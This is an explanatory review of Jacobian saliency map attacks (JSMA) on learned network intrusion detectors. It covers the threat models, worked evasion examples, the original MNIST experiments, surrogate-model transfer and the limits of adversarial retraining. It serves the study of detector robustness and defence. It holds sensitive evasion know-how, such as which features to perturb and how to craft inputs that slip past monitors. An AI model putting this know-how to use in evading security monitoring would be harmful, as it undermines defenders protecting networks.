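# Jacobian saliency map attacks on learned intrusion detectors, and whether adversarial training generalises to real attacks

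## How learned detectors are evaded and hardened

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, patterns that experts have written down from earlier attacks. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that signatures cause few false alarms, but miss attacks that nobody has recorded yet and go out of date quickly. Anomaly detection starts from a model of normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from it, so it can catch new attacks but also flags a good deal of harmless traffic. Many recent systems use a learned detector, which is a classifier trained on labelled examples, or on normal data alone, to mark an input as harmful or harmless.

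An attacker can sometimes make a learned detector miss an attack by changing a few of its input values. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2015, uses the detector's derivatives to choose which values to change. Security researchers have since run JSMA against intrusion detectors and trained detectors on the altered inputs it produces, hoping to make them harder to fool. This training probably helps against further attacks of the same kind, but Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, still treats how much it helps against different attacks as an open question.

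### From packets to an alarm

Suppose an outsider sends a malicious request to a company's web server. The router at the edge of the network passes the request's packets to the detector. There, a feature extractor groups the packets of one conversation into a flow and computes summary numbers, such as the flow's duration, the number of bytes sent each way and the size of the largest packet. Detectors often use summaries because inspecting the contents of every packet takes a lot of computing and fails on encrypted traffic. After scaling, the numbers form the feature vector, which the model turns into a score, such as an estimated probability that the flow is malicious. If the score passes a threshold, an alarm appears on an administrator's console and a person decides how to respond.

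*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) has a compact notation for this. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the feature extraction and $C$ for the classifier. For traffic $t$ and a threshold $\tau$, the alarm goes off when

$$C(\mathcal{E}(t)) > \tau.$$

The attacker controls $t$, and only part of it. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of making one packet bigger, which raises the feature "maximum packet length". It also raises the total number of bytes, whether the attacker wants that or not. And if the model ignores packet length, the padding was for nothing. Other features describe the server's replies, and the server determines those. (This limit depends on the case. If an infected machine inside the network is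 talking to the attacker's own server, the attacker controls both ends of the conversation.)

Most researchers edit the feature vector $\mathcal{E}(t)$ directly, which is called a feature-space attack, instead of altering the traffic itself, which is called a problem-space attack. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with session length. A researcher working in feature space simply enters a longer duration, whereas a problem-space attack requires rewriting the malware so that it pauses between messages. A real attacker could edit the features directly only by taking over the component that extracts them, and an attacker with that much control has easier options than subtle edits.

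An attacker also cannot simply reverse the feature extraction to turn an edited vector into packets, because many packet sequences give the same vector and some vectors correspond to no traffic at all. For example, a flow cannot last longer while the gaps between its packets shrink in both directions, unless extra packets fill the time.

An adversarial example is any input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier mislabel it. A crafted example is one that an algorithm produced, usually by editing the feature vector. A realistic attack is either a real object that still does its harm after being altered, or a feature vector that such an object could produce.

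### Evasion and poisoning

All the attacks above are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, by injecting samples or flipping labels, so that training produces a faulty model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies evasion as a deployment-time attack and poisoning as a training-time attack in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

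To poison a detector, an attacker needs some way to write to its training set. Organisations usually guard that data well, but if the detector retrains on recent traffic, the attacker can try to poison it indirectly by sending traffic and hoping that it ends up in the next batch. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the attacker could not tell whether it had without reading the data set.

JSMA is an evasion attack. Using its adversarial examples for defence changes the training data, but the defender makes the change and labels the examples correctly.

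### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and so can compute its derivatives. A grey-box attacker knows part of the model or has data similar to the model's training data. A black-box attacker can only send inputs. The boundaries between these categories are not fully settled. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, classify an attack that uses the model's confidence scores as grey-box, while NIST classifies it as black-box. elShehaby and Matrawy object to papers that call an attack "black-box" but give the attacker the list of features.

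An attacker who can send traffic to a network intrusion detector does not normally see its verdicts, which go to the administrator's console. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three ways to get feedback anyway. If the detector blocks flagged traffic automatically, the attacker can see which connections are dropped. The attacker may also gain access to the logs, or buy the same commercial product and experiment on it. They find all three difficult. The attacker they consider most realistic alters real traffic, guesses some of the detector's features, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data.

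An attacker who cannot see the detector's model can still use an attack that needs derivatives by training a substitute, often called a surrogate. The attacker crafts examples against the surrogate with full white-box knowledge, then tries them on the real detector. The tendency of an example crafted against one model to fool another is called transferability, and it seems to arise partly because different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. NIST also cites work by Demontis and colleagues, who traced transfer to how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. The attacker no longer needs to see the model but still needs suitable training data and a decent guess at the features, so much of elShehaby and Matrawy's objection still applies.

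### The size of a change

Attack algorithms are designed to keep their changes small, and there are several ways to measure "small". For example, a flow might have three features, each scaled from 0 to 1: duration 0.2, bytes sent 0.5 and largest packet 0.1. Change A adds 0.6 to the duration only, while change B adds 0.1 to every feature.

| Measure | What it computes | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
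| L0 | number of features changed | 1 | 3 |
| L2 | square root of the summed squares of the changes | 0.6 | about 0.17 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one feature | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Rosenberg and colleagues sort the well-known attacks by the measure of change each keeps small. L0 counts the features changed, L2 is the straight-line distance from the original input, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one feature. A large change to a few features can therefore be smaller by L0, but larger by L2 and L-infinity, than a slight change to many. JSMA keeps L0 small, so it tends to change a few features by a large amount. DeepFool keeps L2 small by looking for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps L-infinity small by moving every feature the same short distance, each in the direction that increases the model's error.

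These measures of the size of a change come from image recognition, where a small change is one that people don't notice. Their meaning is much less clear for security features. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a program that calls a function to write a file. There is no sensible way to decide whether reading a file instead would be a smaller change than writing to the Windows registry. Size is also a poor guide to the attacker's effort, since padding a single packet can shift several features at once, while an attacker may be unable to make even a small change to a feature that depends on the server's replies.

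### Training against attacks

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the model is on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average. Write $W$ for the worst loss that the attacker can cause on one input:

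$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The training problem is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the model's loss under the allowed change $\delta$ that raises it most, so computing it means attacking the current model. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over inputs from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is over the model's parameters, which training adjusts to make this average as small as possible.

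Adversarial training, in the strict sense, means solving this approximately. For each batch of training data, the computer runs an attack against the current model and updates the parameters on the resulting examples. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. PGD changes the input in several small steps that increase the loss, and after each step it pulls the input back into the allowed set.

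If the worst-case loss for an input is small, no allowed change will fool the model on that input. In practice PGD only approximates the worst case, so it could miss a more damaging change, although Mądry and colleagues argue from experiments that other gradient-based attacks are unlikely to find one.

The bigger limitation is that the formula covers only the allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$. Suppose $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change of at most 0.1 per feature, so that it includes change B but not change A. A model could then have zero worst-case loss over $\mathcal{S}$ and still fail on A. It could also fail on an attack that adds packets or splits one session into two, unless the resulting change to the feature vector is in $\mathcal{S}$.

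Making $\mathcal{S}$ enormous would not fix this. If the set allows changes of 0.6 to every feature, many harmful flows can be turned into exact copies of harmless ones, and no detector can then label both correctly. Mądry and colleagues make the same point about images, where an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey. The defender has to choose a set, and the relevance of the guarantee depends on that choice.

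Adversarial retraining is simpler than adversarial training. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. In adversarial retraining, the defender trains a model, runs an attack over the training set once, adds the crafted examples with their correct labels, and trains again on the combined set. This works for decision trees as well as neural networks. It also takes less computing than adversarial training, which for a neural network takes roughly eight to ten times the computing of normal training.

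The crafted examples exploit the weak spots of the first model. Retraining on them produces a second model with a different decision boundary, which may have weak spots of its own that nobody has searched for. According to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), adding adversarial examples to the training data "does not offer robustness guarantees on novel kinds of attacks".

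Intrusion-detection papers often call both procedures "adversarial training". *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) uses the term for generating PGD examples and then mixing them into the training data. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) uses it for adding a slightly perturbed copy of each malicious sample. Other papers, including *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks* (2020), use it for the min-max version. To tell which procedure a detector went through, one has to check when the adversarial examples were crafted and against which model.

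### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every decision of a detector falls into one of four boxes, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Harmless | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Detection rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the detector flags.
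- False alarm rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless inputs that it flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real attacks.
- Accuracy: (TP + TN) / all inputs.
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of the two is low.

Accuracy is the most familiar of these and the least useful when attacks are rare. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, consider a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, working on data with one attack for every hundred harmless inputs. With 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless flows, it catches 99 of the attacks and raises 100 false alarms, so about half of its alarms are wrong. Its F1 is 0.66 and its accuracy is 99.0%. A detector that never raises an alarm would have very slightly higher accuracy, because it would classify 10,000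 flows correctly instead of 9,999.

Intrusions can account for far fewer than one in a hundred records on a real network. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, twenty of them from intrusions. Even if the detector flags all twenty, its false alarm rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to check the alarms by then.

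Accuracy also hides evasion. If an attacker disguises 50 of the 99 attacks that the first detector caught, the detection rate falls from 99% to 49%, but accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.5%.

For this reason, studies of evasion usually report a figure for the altered inputs alone. Robust accuracy is the share of adversarial examples that the model still classifies correctly. Attack success rate, as Alatawi defines it, is the share of adversarial attack samples that the detector classifies as normal traffic. When every altered input is an attack and the detector has only two labels, the two rates add up to 100%, and robust accuracy is the detection rate on altered attacks. A detector that flags everything would then score 100%, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

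### Four tests of a defence

A defence generalises if the hardened detector works against attacks it was not trained on. Defences generalise to different degrees, and one that does well on an easy test can do badly on a harder one.

The mildest test of a hardened detector uses new examples of the same attack. The defender hardens the detector on JSMA examples, then runs JSMA on flows that were not in the training data. Examples generated against the original detector test little more than whether the hardened one recognises a familiar kind of edit. Generating them against the hardened detector lets the attacker search for its new weak spots. NIST wants defences tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, because many past defences looked effective until they faced such attacks.

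A second test changes the method used to craft the adversarial examples, for instance from JSMA to FGSM. A detector trained only on large edits to one or two features is then tested on small edits to all of them, roughly the difference between A and B in the table of sizes. The inputs may still be feature vectors that no real network traffic could produce.

In a realistic attack, the altered flow, file or sentence has to exist and still serve its purpose, which rules out many of the edits that a feature-space algorithm would choose. A realistic attack can also include changes that such an algorithm would never make, such as the side effects of editing a real object.

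The hardest test uses attacks made by people, either recordings of actual attacks or the work of red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. People do not need to compute derivatives or stay close to an existing example. NIST describes a case in which attackers evaded a commercial detector of phishing pages by cropping, masking and blurring images. A human attack may also not be an attempt at evasion, since someone who wants to damage a plant might not know that it has a learned detector. A hardened detector that catches such an attack has handled something unfamiliar, but not necessarily an attacker who was trying to evade it.

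## The original attack on handwritten digits

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced JSMA as an attack on image classifiers in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016, first circulated in November 2015). They tried to make a neural network misread a handwritten digit as another digit of their choice while changing as few pixels as possible. Security researchers call this a targeted attack because the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. For an intrusion detector with only two labels, the target is always "harmless".

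Papernot and colleagues used the derivatives of the network's outputs, which show how changing each pixel raises or lowers the network's output for each class. Previous attacks on neural networks mostly used the derivative of the training error. Their attack is white-box, but it doesn't require the training data.

### A network with two inputs

The idea is easiest to see in a toy network that Papernot and colleagues trained to compute logical AND. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. The output should be 1 if both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise.

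For the input (1, 0.37), the second number rounds to 0, so the correct output is 0. The network outputs 0.11, which rounds to 0. For (1, 0.43), the correct output is still 0, but the network outputs 0.95. Increasing the second number by 0.06 raised the output by 0.84, fourteen times as much.

The network has a steep step between 0 and 1, as it should, but the step is near 0.4 instead of 0.5, so inputs just below 0.5 end up on the wrong side of it. Elsewhere, for instance where either input is close to 0, the output hardly responds to small changes, so an attacker would waste effort there. The attacker can use the derivatives to find inputs near a steep part.

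### Scoring the features

Suppose a network $F$ takes $M$ features and gives $N$ outputs, one for each class. The forward derivative is the table of how fast each output changes with each feature, which mathematicians call the Jacobian:

$$\nabla F(X) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j(X)}{\partial x_i}\right]_{i \in 1..M,\; j \in 1..N}$$

For a digit image with 784 pixels and ten classes, the Jacobian has 7,840 entries, one for each pairing of a pixel with a class. Papernot and colleagues compute it by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the input forwards. The entries are derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, with the weights held fixed, whereas training uses derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. The method works for any network without loops whose neurons have differentiable activation functions. A decision tree has no useful derivatives because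 its output changes in steps, so JSMA can attack one only through a substitute model.

The saliency map turns the table into one score per feature. For a target class $t$ and an attacker who increases features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$S(X,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \;\text{ or }\; \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

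A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the target class's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. Any other pixel's score is the product of the sizes of the two effects, so a high score means that brightening the pixel greatly raises the target's output and greatly lowers the combined output of the others. An attacker who decreases features uses the same formula with both conditions reversed.

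With two output probabilities the formula becomes much simpler. Call the other class $o$. The probabilities add up to 1, so $F_o = 1 - F_t$, and whatever one gains the other loses:

$$\frac{\partial F_o}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S(X,t)[i] = \left(\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

whenever $\partial F_t / \partial x_i$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The two conditions have become one, and ranking features by saliency is the same as ranking them by steepness. The same thing happens with ten probabilities, because the other nine always add up to $1 - F_t$.

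Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives of the logits, the ten raw scores that the network's final step (the softmax) converts into probabilities, rather than of the probabilities themselves. The softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made the saliency maps less accurate. Logits don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a pixel can raise the target's logit and the others' as well, which makes the two conditions separate.

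(The literature is confused about who used which. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits Carlini and Wagner with switching JSMA from logits to probabilities. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, credit them with the opposite switch. According to Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Papernot's group used logits in the original paper and probabilities in a later one on a defence called defensive distillation. They checked this with Papernot's group. So "JSMA" can mean either version.)

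### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

With logits, very few single pixels meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels that both fail:

| | Effect on the target | Combined effect on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 |

Changing pixel 1 alone greatly raises the target class's output but also slightly raises the outputs of the other classes. Changing pixel 2 alone greatly lowers the other classes' outputs but also slightly lowers the target's. Each pixel therefore scores zero on its own. Changing both together raises the target's output and lowers the others, which meets both conditions and gives a score of 4.5 × 5.9, or about 26.6.

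The digit attack therefore looks for the best pair $(p, q)$:

$$\arg\max_{(p,q)} \left(\sum_{i=p,q} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\right) \times \left|\sum_{i=p,q} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The sum on the left must be positive, and the sum inside the bars must be negative. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Groups of three would let pixels compensate for one another even more, but there are far more of them to check.

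If the attacker uses probabilities instead of logits, searching over pairs of features has no benefit. The score of a pair is then the square of its summed derivatives, so the best pair is the two features with the largest derivatives.

### The loop and its two parameters

The attack on a digit image runs as follows:

1. Compute the forward derivative for the current version of the image.
2. Score every pair of pixels that is still available and pick the best.
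3. Change both pixels by a fixed amount, $\theta$.
4. Take any pixel that has reached the end of its range out of the search.
5. Go back to step 1, unless the network now gives the target label, the budget has run out, or no pixels remain.

Papernot and colleagues set $\theta$ to +1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so every chosen pixel goes straight to full brightness and then drops out of the search. They had tried smaller and negative values, but these increased the number of pixels the attack had to change.

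The other parameter, $\Upsilon$, caps the share of features that the attack may change. Each round changes two pixels, which gives a maximum number of rounds of

$$\left\lfloor \frac{784 \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor.$$

The main experiment used a cap of 14.5%, which allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels.

The search is greedy and never undoes a change. It recomputes the derivatives after every round, because each edit to the image changes them, but it doesn't check whether the last edit helped.

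### An alarm with four features

A much smaller case can be done by hand. Suppose that a detector reads four features between 0 and 1, and sounds an alarm if

$$3a + b - 2c + 0.5d - 1 > 0.$$

The attacker's traffic has the values (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4), giving a score of 2.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2.0, which triggers the alarm. Converting the score to a probability would multiply all four derivatives by the same factor, so the squared weights give the saliency ranking.

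| Feature | Value | Weight | Change that lowers the score | Squared weight | Score after pushing this feature to its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 3 | decrease | 9 | −0.4 |
| b | 0.6 | 1 | decrease | 1 | 1.4 |
| c | 0.1 | −2 | increase | 4 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.5 | decrease | 0.25 | 1.8 |

An attacker who can move any feature in either direction starts with *a*. Setting it to 0 takes the score to −0.4 and silences the alarm with one change. (The version that works in pairs would have lowered *b* as well, for no benefit.)

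A version of the attack that may only increase features, like the main digit attack, can use only *c*. Raising *c* to 1 lowers the score to 0.2, which still triggers the alarm. No useful feature is left to change, so the attack fails.

Now suppose the attacker can't control *a*, perhaps because it describes the server's replies. Raising *c* to 1 and lowering *b* to 0 brings the score to −0.4, so two changes in opposite directions are enough. An attack that only increases features can get the score no lower than 0.2, and one that only decreases them can get it no lower than 1.2, by setting both *b* and *d* to 0.

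The same detector can be easy or impossible to evade on the same input, depending on which features the attacker can change and in which direction.

### Ninety thousand altered digits

Papernot and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small, well-known image network. They trained it on 60,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. It classified 99.41% of the test images correctly.

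The experiment tested the attack on 10,000 test images, targeting each of the nine other digits in turn, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The network gave the target label in 97.05% of them. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.03% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Failed attempts changed as many pixels as the limit allowed, so the average over all attempts is slightly higher, at 4.45%.

The same attack had the same success rate, 97.05%, on 10,000 training images, so training the network on those images with their correct labels did not protect them.

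Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time, in a smaller test of 9,000 examples. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise a digit. Another probable reason is that most of a digit image is already black, which leaves fewer pixels to darken.

Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Part of this makes sense because the attack can only add ink, and adding strokes can turn a 1 into an 8 but not an 8 into a 1. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that difficult pairs took more changes to move away from the original digit, but then about as many as easy pairs to reach the target.

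A defender might want to know in advance which inputs are vulnerable. For this, Papernot and colleagues propose what they call the adversarial distance, the share of features that score zero in the first saliency map:

$$A(X,t) = 1 - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i} \mathbf{1}_{S(X,t)[i] > 0}$$

The closer the distance is to 1, the fewer features the attacker can start with. When it was computed over pairs of pixels and averaged for each pair of digits, its pattern was close to that of the measured difficulty. In the four-feature alarm, the distance is 0.75 for an attacker who can only increase features and 0.25 for one who can only decrease them, which fits the outcome. But the distance depends on how many features are useful, not on how steep they are. If the attacker who can only decrease features can no longer change *a*, the distance rises only to 0.5, although the attack has gone from needing one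 change to being impossible.

### Could people still read the digits?

An attack that makes a classifier label a 3 as an 8 should leave an image that people still read as a 3. To check this, Papernot and colleagues showed original and altered images to 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which.

People named the digit correctly in 95.3% of the unaltered images. They were right about 90% of the time when up to 14.29% of the pixels were changed (112 pixels, the most the budget allowed), and 71% of the time when more were changed.

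Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the changes, but their test showed only that people could still read the digit. They did not ask participants whether the images looked tampered with. The altered images have scattered bright specks and can be detected with a simple statistic, the summed squared difference between neighbouring pixels, which was always higher than in normal images.

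### Cost and later variants

Accounts of JSMA's speed differ. *Adversarial Examples* calls it very slow. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per example on a graphics processor. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) calls it relatively fast and reports nine altered digits in two seconds on a laptop.

The difference comes mostly from input size, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, because each image had 299 × 299 × 3 values and a single step would have taken about $2^{36}$ (roughly 70 billion) operations. Without the search for pairs, JSMA's success rate dropped sharply. But a network flow described by 80 features has only 3,160 pairs, so the search takes little enough computation to be practical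 against an intrusion detector.

Wiyatno and Xu later modified JSMA so that the attacker doesn't have to choose which wrong class to aim for or whether to raise or lower features. In each round, their Maximal JSMA tries every class and both directions, changes the highest-scoring pair of pixels, and stops if the classifier gives any wrong label. It also records past changes so that it doesn't move a pixel back and forth. On one of their digit classifiers, it changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for the original attack aimed at whichever wrong digit was easiest.

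With smaller steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any pixel, Maximal JSMA changed about 31 pixels instead of 15, but the L2 distance from the original image fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

Weighted JSMA, by Combey and colleagues, corrects how the saliency score weights competing classes. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 and the other classes zero, and the attacker wants it to choose the second class. The original score gives the logits of the unlikely classes as much weight as the logit of the leading class, although lowering the unlikely classes' logits achieves nothing. The weighted version multiplies each competing class's derivative by that class's current probability. A further version, Taylor JSMA, also accounts for how far a pixel is from full brightness.

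On their own LeNet, the original JSMA succeeded on 87.3% of attempts, the weighted version on 97.0% and the Taylor version on 98.7%. Successful attacks changed an average of 44.6 pixels with the original, 38.1 with the weighted version and 35.5 with the Taylor version.

JSMA's 87.3% success rate is well below the 97% that Papernot and colleagues reported for a network of nearly the same design. Combey and colleagues attribute the gap to their network's better training. Its accuracy on the test images was hardly higher (99.49% against 99.41%), but it fitted the training images more closely (99.98% against 98.93%). When they attacked a less accurate network, JSMA's success rate rose to 96.7%. The 97% therefore depends on the network as well as the attack, and accuracy on test images would not have revealed this difference between the networks.

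With a two-class detector, the weighting does not change the ranking of features, because the probability of the only competing class multiplies every feature's score by the same number. The Taylor correction could still matter, since a feature with a steep gradient is of little use to the attacker if it is already near its limit.

Later attacks can succeed by changing fewer pixels than JSMA. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average to get an image classified as a randomly chosen digit, while versions of JSMA changed 45 to 56. *σ-zero* (2024) succeeded on every image against two digit classifiers, changing a median of 22 pixels for one and 13 for the other. Security researchers still use JSMA largely because it is simple, reasonably fast on small inputs, and available in a public software library.

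### Retraining on the altered digits

The original paper also tests JSMA as a source of training data. In an analysis they call preliminary, Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 altered digits to the training set, trained a new network, and ran the attack on it. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the attack had to change 37.5% more pixels, but roughly nine attempts in ten still succeeded.

Combey and colleagues did something similar with 20,000 examples and included their own variants, which gives a glimpse of how far the protection spreads. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after retraining on examples from the original JSMA:

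| Attack | Ordinary network | Network retrained on JSMA examples |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 77.9% |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 84.8% |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 85.1% |

The retrained network was also more resistant to the two variants, although it was not trained on their examples. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because all three attacks brighten pairs of pixels chosen by nearly the same score. Oddly, retraining on Weighted JSMA examples gave less protection against Weighted JSMA (90.1% of attempts succeeded) than retraining on examples from the original attack. At least three quarters of attempts still succeeded in every combination of training examples and attack. Accuracy on normal digits barely changed, at about 99.3%.

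### What to expect of other detectors

The algorithm does not require its input to be an image. If other learned detectors behave like the digit network, the attack implies four predictions about them.

Some theory suggests that an attacker should only have to change a few features. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that for a network with $m$ classes, changing about $m$ features should be enough to reach any class from any input. The networks they consider are made up of many linear pieces. Within one piece, adjusting about $m$ features can move all $m$ outputs a little in any desired direction. The attacker can keep adjusting the same features in the next piece, so the number of changed features stays at about $m$ however much their values change. On MNIST, they found examples where changing the same 11 pixels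 in different ways turned a digit into any of the other nine.

By that reasoning, about two feature changes should be enough to fool a two-class detector if features can take any value, but real features have limits. In the four-feature alarm, changing *c* alone would have been enough if its range had extended to 1.1 instead of 1.

Changing a feature with a large derivative should also affect the output more than changing one with a small derivative. This is exactly true for a linear detector, within the limits of each feature's range. It is less reliable for a deep network, because a derivative describes very small changes and JSMA makes the largest change possible. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured this on classifiers of small colour photographs, partway through an attack. The correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing a pixel was 0.10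 to 0.28 for nine models built to resist other kinds of attack, and slightly negative for an ordinary model. The attack in that paper still uses derivatives to suggest changes, but keeps a change only if it helps. With ten pixels out of 1,024, it left the ordinary model correct on 0.1% of the images. Without the check, the share of images still classified correctly was 9 to 29 percentage points higher, depending on the model. JSMA has no such check, so when it fails, a better search might still succeed.

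About 3% of the attempts on digits failed, mostly on certain pairs of digits. A detector might likewise be easy to fool about one type of intrusion and hard to fool about another, and an average success rate would hide the difference. Adversarial training can also make attacks fail more often. In the 2026 experiments, one model trained on few-pixel attacks still classified 58% of the images correctly after the attacker had changed 20 pixels.

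Finally, the attacker needs either the model itself or a good substitute. Several of the same researchers tested substitutes in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They attacked a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained and hosted for them, and they could see only the labels it returned. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, asked the classifier to label them, and trained a substitute on the results. They then used the substitute's Jacobian to generate new images in the directions where its output changed most, asked for labels again, and repeated this for six rounds.

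The substitute classified only 67% of digits correctly, but 78.7% of the examples crafted against it with the fast gradient sign method also fooled MetaMind's classifier. For a second substitute, which started from 150 MNIST images, that share was 84.2%. JSMA's examples transferred about as well for changes of a similar size. So a good substitute doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its decision boundary lies close to the target's.

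An attacker who relies on a substitute also has to change more features to fool the real classifier than to fool the substitute. Combey and colleagues tested this on traffic signs with an untargeted version of JSMA. Changing 1% of the features fooled the substitute 66% of the time and the real classifier 43% of the time. Changing 5% raised those rates to 96% and 72%. In both studies the attacker could get labels from the real classifier, which outsiders can seldom do with an intrusion detector.

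## The attack on network intrusion detectors

Researchers were running JSMA on network data by 2017, and most of them used NSL-KDD. This is an improved version of a 1999 data set, with 125,973 training records and about 22,500 test records. Each record describes one connection with 41 features and has one of five labels: benign, denial of service (DoS), probe (scanning a network for information), remote to local (R2L, where an outsider gets into a machine) or user to root (U2R, where someone with an ordinary account gains administrator privileges).

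Three of the features are categorical: the protocol, the service (web, mail and so on) and a flag for the state of the connection. Neural networks need numbers, so researchers usually give each possible value its own yes-or-no input, which turns the 41 features into about 120 inputs. A mail connection has a 1 for mail and a 0 for each of the dozens of other services. JSMA does not require exactly one service to be on, so it can easily produce a connection marked as both mail and chat.

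### The first results

Maria Rigaki tried FGSM and JSMA against several kinds of classifier in a 2017 master's thesis, *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers*. The attacker did not know the classifier. Accuracy fell by 5% to 28%, and the altered records differed from the originals by 6.25%. Rigaki does not attribute either figure to one attack in the abstract, but the 6.25% probably comes from JSMA, because FGSM changes almost every feature. Wang, in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries* (2018), compared several well-known attacks on the same data and examined what individual features contributed.

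*Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (Clements, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a much smaller change was enough to fool Kitsune, a detector that learns from normal traffic alone. Kitsune computes about 100 statistics for each packet and its channel, compresses them, tries to reconstruct them, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. JSMA changed 2.33 features on average, while the elastic-net method, a different attack, changed 1.21. The abstract gives an average of 1.38, which is not a JSMA result and matches none of the paper's detailed results.

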